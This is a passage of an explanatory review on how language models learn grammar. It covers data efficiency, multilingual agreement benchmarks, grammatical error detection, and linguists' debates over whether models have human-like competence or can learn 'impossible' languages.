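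The methods that helped most changed how the model learns from each sentence. Masked models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides, did better than standard ones in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, and GPT-BERT, which combines the two methods, did best. Both of the 2025 winners also hid easy words less often during training. Masked models gain efficiency partly by using words that come later in the text, which makes them less like human listeners, who haven't heard those words yet.

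Imitating a child's experience helped less. Many teams sorted the text from simple to complex, since adults speak more simply to young children, but this did not consistently improve results. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from CHILDES or Wikipedia. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the child-like text did much better on "wanna" (85% against 51% at 50 million words) but worse on questions (54% against 59%).

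Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to such differences, and conclude that models and children learn in different ways. The conclusion is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak, because linguists disagree about how important child-directed speech is. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to speak. Bazin and colleagues make a stronger case that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor prove that language learning needs innate grammar.

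### Accuracy follows the supply of text

Data efficiency matters most for languages with little written text. A child learning Fijian presumably hears about as many words as a child learning English, but a model has far less text to learn from in Fijian than in English. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train models, about 41% of the pages are in English and about 0.0001% are in Fijian.

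*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) introduced 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all testing whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. The original study of 42 models found that accuracy rises with a language's share of Common Crawl. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the test with newer models. These are averages for the largest model in each of six families, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3:

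| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Welsh, Gujarati | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models have learned some agreement in the bottom group, but not much. Some languages in this group, such as Gothic, have no native speakers left to compare the models with. The base version of TinyAya, a small model designed for languages with little text, also did much worse in this group, scoring 62.1% compared with 97.6% in the top group.

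Post-training lowered accuracy in every group. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it does the most harm in languages with the least text. The drop in those languages was the smallest in percentage points, at 2.8, but their base models had a smaller lead over guessing. Post-training removed 18% of that lead, compared with 7% in the group with the most text.

Here too, some of the low scores reflect the test method as well as the models' knowledge. When Chen and Jumelet asked the models which sentence was correct, instead of comparing probabilities, the average for base models fell from 82% to 70%. Starting with a short phrase in the language being tested, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", raised the average to 84%, and languages with little text gained most.

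A small model can learn agreement from much less text than the largest models use. The Goldfish models have only 125 million parameters, and each trains on a single language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that they average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages. A table in *BLiMPPI* compares a Goldfish model trained on up to one gigabyte of text with Llama 70B, which has about 560 times as many parameters:

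| Language | Goldfish, agreement | Llama 70B, agreement | Goldfish, polarity items | Llama 70B, polarity items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 98.4% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| Slovak | 95.2% | 91.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Greek | 98.8% | 99.3% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Urdu | 96.4% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

A gigabyte is probably somewhat more than 100 million words in a language like Icelandic, a few times what a five-year-old has heard. Large models may therefore do poorly in a language because it makes up so little of their training text, as well as because little text exists in it. But many languages have less than a gigabyte, and tests of polarity items (words like "ever") in these languages are small. The Icelandic test has 47 pairs, of which EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, got three right.

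Researchers have begun to collect child-scale training text in other languages. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) covers 45 languages, with 100 million words for those that have the most text and one million for those that have the least. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the fourth round of the BabyLM challenge (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

### Facts about 2,660 languages

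A model can also know facts about a language without being able to use it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of such facts using the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of language features such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The paper turned the database's 192 features into multiple-choice questions covering 2,660 languages.

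GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% correct. All the models beat random guessing, but none beat always choosing the most common answer for each feature. Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger Wikipedia and more digital text.

The test shows that these models had little detailed knowledge of most languages' grammar, but it doesn't measure language ability. Most English speakers couldn't say how English "codes nominal plurality" either, though they routinely add "-s" to nouns. Newer models may also know more than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

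### M-GATE's hard sentences

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models can detect grammatical errors in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Three linguists per language wrote sentences, half of them with an error. In one Finnish example, "to Thailand" is written "Thaimaaseen" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan".

A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it, and the team kept the hardest 50 faulty and 50 correct sentences in each language. The models answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

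The team scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. The result is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are no better than chance, and −1 if every answer is wrong. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.

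The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones. In a set of 50 of each, that means TP = 39, FN = 11, TN = 29 and FP = 21:

MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37

The published score of 0.36 is the average of the scores for the separate languages. An MCC of 0.36 corresponds to about 68% correct answers. Of the 53 models, all released up to June 2026, 29 scored at or below zero even with their best settings.

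Burkert and colleagues also tested five models on 541 sentences that had fooled at most one of the five selection models:

| Model | Hard sentences, all languages | Hard sentences, English | Easier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

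The difference between the first and last columns shows how much the selection of sentences affects accuracy. The team describes the easier sentences as free of adversarial selection, but it left out those that had fooled two or more models, which makes this set unusually easy. Accuracy on a typical error probably lies between the two columns, likely nearer the higher one. The sentences also differ between languages, so a higher score in English than in Polish doesn't show that a model knows English better.

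The labels follow language academies and similar authorities, so "grammatical" here means something different from what linguists mean by it. The English sentences test points such as "it is important that he go" and "were" instead of "was" in imagined situations, where many native speakers would say "goes" and "was". A model that accepts "goes" and "was" has learned how people talk, even if an editor would correct them.

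The team did not test ordinary speakers and leaves a human score to future work. It suggests that native speakers would catch these errors, but it also told the linguists to look for mistakes that native speakers commonly make. People would surely miss some of them, so M-GATE doesn't establish whether the models are below human level. The team works for RWS, which sells translation and other language services, and evidence that models can't replace expert checking suits its business. The team published its method but keeps the sentences private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

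M-GATE's translation test is a better basis for comparing languages because it uses the same 100 English sentences for all of them. A model translates each sentence into another language and back, and three other models rate how much of the meaning survived. On the harder half of the sentences, models averaged 0.88 out of 1 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across 29 languages, the scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which means that each tenfold increase in that share goes with a roughly similar improvement.

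Maltese is an exception, with a score of 0.74 despite having only 0.003% of Common Crawl's pages. It is an official language of the European Union, which produces many carefully translated documents. For the ten languages with the least support, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the earliest and latest models in the study, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The study can't show whether developers found more text in these languages or made better use of what there was.

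## Competence: whether matching behaviour shows the same knowledge

A learner that needs thousands of times as much text as a child could still end up knowing the same things about English. Researchers can't observe that knowledge, a speaker's competence, in people or in models. They infer it from behaviour:

1. Speakers pass tests of grammar because they know the language.
2. Language models pass the same tests.
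3. Systems that behave alike have similar knowledge.
4. Language models therefore know the language as speakers do.

Few linguists would dispute the first step. The second is true of some tests but not others. Leading models beat the average person on most minimal pairs, but no model predicts how much people reread garden-path sentences. The third step causes most of the disagreement. A pupil and a pocket calculator both give 391 for 17 × 23, although the pupil works in decimal digits and the calculator in binary. Errors are better evidence of the method. A pupil who forgets to carry the 2 gets 371, a mistake the calculator never makes. A human-like pattern of errors is therefore better evidence of shared knowledge than a human-level score. Even similar errors can mislead, though. Ding's work on garden-path sentences suggests that models keep traces of the wrong reading, as people do, but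 for a reason specific to transformers.

The more modest conclusion that models have some form of grammatical knowledge doesn't need the third step. Probes that find a grammaticality signal support this conclusion, as do experiments that change a model's predictions by altering its hidden states. Showing that this knowledge is the same as a speaker's is much harder.

### Knowledge and its use in a machine

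Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no distinction between competence and performance. When people misread a nested sentence, extra time often lets them get it right, so they had the knowledge and something else caused the error. Katzir held that a model's misreading comes from a fault in its knowledge, and that extra time won't help. GPT-3.5, for example, called "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" nonsensical, and did so again when Katzir told it to think longer.

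This objection has not held up well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got most of the hardest nested sentences in CenterBench right once it could write out intermediate steps. A different difficulty is that models' answers about grammar don't reliably match the probabilities they use to write, as Song and colleagues found. It is unclear which of the two would count as a model's competence.

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to inferring competence from models' test results. Linguists designed their tests to uncover competence in people. Models don't acquire language by the same mechanisms, and similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, as when birds and airplanes both fly. In Callegari and Simonsen's view, models have no competence in the human sense, so the tests measure only performance. They accept using the tests for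 that purpose.

Similar output doesn't establish a similar process. But a linguist who rules out competence because of how models learn has decided the question before looking at any results. The comparison of language models to airplanes can also be used to argue that models have competence, because an airplane does fly, and the same physics of lift applies to its wings and a bird's.

Lappin reaches a similar view from experiments. In the cases he reviews, models match or exceed people at agreement and come close to them in judging acceptability, but they process language in very different ways. He suggests that people, whose memory is limited, have learned to filter and suppress information, while models retain it. This would explain why an irrelevant picture changes a model's rating of a sentence but hardly affects a person's. If Lappin is right, similar scores come from different processes,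 which counts against the third step but not against the more modest conclusion.

### Models as theories of language

Some researchers think language models have already overturned linguistic theory. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that they refute Chomsky's approach to language. He pointed out that they seem to have few problems with agreement or pronouns, and that they keep a whole discourse coherent, which formal theories had not tried to explain.

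In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call language models "useless for linguistics". They describe human language as a mental system that builds hierarchical structures, which determine meaning, and a language model as one that calculates probabilities over strings of words. They add that children go through stages in which they use structures that adults don't, and that nothing similar happens in a model's training.

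Bolhuis and colleagues wrote one of the 25 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered all of them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They hold that models can teach linguists something about language but don't replace linguistic theory, which they regard as the best available account of what speakers know.

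Futrell and Mahowald argue that critics such as Bolhuis and colleagues wrongly assume that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. People learn language from sound, they reply, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. They also cite work on yes-or-no questions. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order, but a 2025 study found that models given a more realistic training objective learned the rule based on sentence structure from the same data. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models can analyse sentences incorrectly and don't always generalise as people do.

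Futrell and Mahowald think language models can help linguistics most in the study of learning. Models acquire much of a language with general and fairly weak preferences, which suggests that a child's innate expectations could also be softer than Chomsky's followers have assumed. Researchers can also retrain a model on altered text or change its internal states, which they can't do to a child. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small model at home uses only about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

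One commentator, Resnik, doubts that a model's mechanisms will resemble the brain's. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation, so success at a task doesn't reveal the mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark they could examine. That is a good reason to study models, but it doesn't show that models and speakers have the same knowledge, just as examining a shark wouldn't show that dolphins sense electric fields.

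Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks critics are asking for the wrong evidence and that "what counts is use". Murphy and colleagues had treated models' failure to draw a sentence's tree in the style of Chomsky's current theory as evidence against them. Lupyan's five-year-old can't draw one either, or explain why a sentence is ungrammatical, yet speaks very well.

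The ability to make explicit judgments seems to be separate from the ability to write. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write ungrammatical or meaningless ones. Further training on a small set of instructions that included no grammaticality judgments apparently enabled models to separate grammar from meaning.

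The strongest models clearly have competence in English if the word means the ability to use language well, which is a reasonable definition and probably the everyday one. Chomsky, however, was asking about the knowledge that makes this use possible, and two proficient users might differ in that knowledge, as the pupil and the calculator do.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

Linguists have one more argument against treating models as theories of human competence, and it concerns what models can learn besides real languages:

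1. Children can acquire only certain kinds of language. The rules of these languages depend on phrases, never on counting words.
2. A model of human competence should have the same limits.
3. Language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones.
4. They are therefore not models of human competence.

In a 2023 *New York Times* article, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn languages that humans can learn and languages that humans can't "with equal facility".

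The evidence about people is too limited to support the argument. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people both real rules of a foreign language and invented, "impossible" rules that depended on word position. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that participants learned impossible Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. The participants were also adults, who may treat such rules as puzzles, and nobody can raise a child on an impossible language to find out what would happen.

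Researchers don't agree on what makes a language impossible. A language may not exist simply because it would be useless, like an English in which people say every sentence four times. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) gives this example and reserves "impossible" for languages that violate innate expectations specific to language.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made impossible languages by changing English text. Their rules apply to tokens, but the table treats each word as one token:

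| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | very his He bookshelf cleans messy |
| Fixed shuffle, with one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | messy He bookshelf his cleans very |
| Local shuffle, with the same reordering in every group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Words 1, 3 and 5, then words 2, 4 and 6 | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
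| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Counting, with a marker for the singular four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

The team trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language and measured its perplexity. English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed languages were much closer to English, and the counting languages hardly differed from a control in which the marker comes straight after the verb.

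Since perplexity averages over every word, Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the markers alone. The models predicted the markers best in the control language, but they also learned the counting rules. Counting tokens, which people don't use, was easier for them than counting words. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 struggles with impossible languages.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that any learner should find the shuffled languages hard, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a fixed shuffle amounts to a separate language for every sentence length. Models did almost as well on other impossible languages as on English, and Bowers and Mitchell take even one such success as proof that models lack human expectations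 about language. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible variant was harder to learn than English.

Both descriptions fit the data. But the gap was smallest for the counting rules, which are closest to what linguists mean by an impossible rule. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules are based on phrases. For example, the control for the counting rules is "straight after the verb", which is also a rule about position.

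### Conflicting results since 2024

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 languages with impossible versions made by shuffling or reversing the text, using about 10 million words of English and matching text in the other languages. In 11 of the 12, GPT-2 had lower perplexity on the real language than on any of its impossible versions. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the real language, but the difference was not reliable.

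The boundary between real and shuffled languages disappeared in comparisons across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. If ease of learning explained which languages exist, Arabic should be less likely to exist than this shuffled English.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla tested GPT-2 on nine languages, each altered in six ways. The model did better on the real language than on the altered version in only 28 of the 54 cases, which is no better than chance (p = 0.892). It even did better on fully reversed English and Italian than on the real languages.

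Some of the 54 cases are weak tests. One change swaps only the first and third tokens of each sentence, leaving most of the text unchanged, and the real version came out ahead in only two of nine languages. Without that change, the real version came out ahead in 26 of 45 cases, which still isn't reliably above chance. Ziv and colleagues used a different tokeniser and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues. They admit that such choices could change the results, but argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't depend so heavily on them.

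It does seem fragile. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger gap for the same size of GPT-2. Its average surprisal per token was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 with a negation rule that depends on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 for reversed text, each from a single training run. Depending on the study, reversed text can be easier than the original, slightly harder or more than twice as surprising.

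In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested one explanation of the results with invented languages. In natural language, words that help to predict each other usually stand close together, a property called information locality, and shuffling destroys it. The invented languages have six symbols, and neighbouring symbols do not help to predict each other. In a simplified version, the sequences "b c a" and "c b a" alternate to give "b c c b a a". Each symbol's neighbours belong to the other sequence, so the useful clue is two places back. With more sequences, the clue is further back.

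The team calls a language k-antilocal if

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The example is 1-antilocal, and the experiment tested values up to k = 8, where the clue is nine places back.

GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all eight languages, but it took longer to learn them as k increased. It learned control languages, built from the same sequences without mixing them, much faster. A masked model, which also sees later symbols, learned both kinds of language equally easily. McInnerney and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference for nearby clues comes from predicting each symbol from earlier ones only, as listeners must, although the two models differ in other ways.

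These languages are far simpler than English, but they show that learning a language more slowly is different from being unable to learn it. Slowness matters more for a child, who hears a limited number of words, than for a model that can keep training. A model's preference for natural over impossible languages can also change. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this preference was stronger in a model first trained on artificial structures.

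Leivada and colleagues object that Kallini and colleagues rank impossible languages arbitrarily, without specifying how many rules, or which ones, each language violates. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) would rather use models' successes and failures to find out which preferences help a learner acquire language. Futrell and Mahowald share this view.

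The impossible-languages argument has some force against treating models as theories of how children learn, but it has little to do with what a trained model knows. A person who could somehow have learned counting rules as a child would not know English any less well, and the same is true of a model trained on English.

### Grammar and everything else

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that many disputes about models' competence mix up. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including its sounds, word forms, syntax and word meanings. Functional competence is understanding and using language in the world, which takes logical reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

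The division between language and thought comes from neuroscience. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, have great trouble with grammar but can still solve logic puzzles and compose music. Brain scans also show a network that responds to language but not to mathematics or computer code. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes this division, arguing that even if adults use separate mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately.

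The distinction between formal and functional competence helps in interpreting test results. People who answered that the man in the garden-path sentence hunted the deer were partly drawing on what they know about hunters, so the question tested functional as well as formal competence.

In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged models surprisingly good at formal competence and patchy at functional competence. Their judgment of functional competence is now out of date as a general description. Reasoning models answered all of Dentella and colleagues' questions about who kissed and deceived whom, and o1 worked out pronunciation rules in most of the invented languages it saw. But Kelly and colleagues found that models are still unreliable, even on easy questions. Lappin reports that models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another drops quickly on material unlike their training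 examples.

The first judgment was mainly about English. In Chen and Jumelet's study, large models often got agreement wrong in languages with little text. A model may therefore reason well in English but make elementary grammatical errors in Abkhaz, which is the opposite of the pattern Mahowald and colleagues described.

They also suggested that, to master both kinds of competence, a model might need specialised mechanisms for grammar, like those the brain seems to have. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such mechanisms in five models. They used ten tasks, half of them formal. For each task, they found the model's circuit, which is the smallest set of its connections that can do the task while the rest of the network receives misleading input.

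Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks or with one another, so there was no single grammar network. But when Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own type. They conclude that formal tasks may share some mechanisms. They attribute recent gains in reasoning to intensive post-training, with no division between grammar and thought built into the models.
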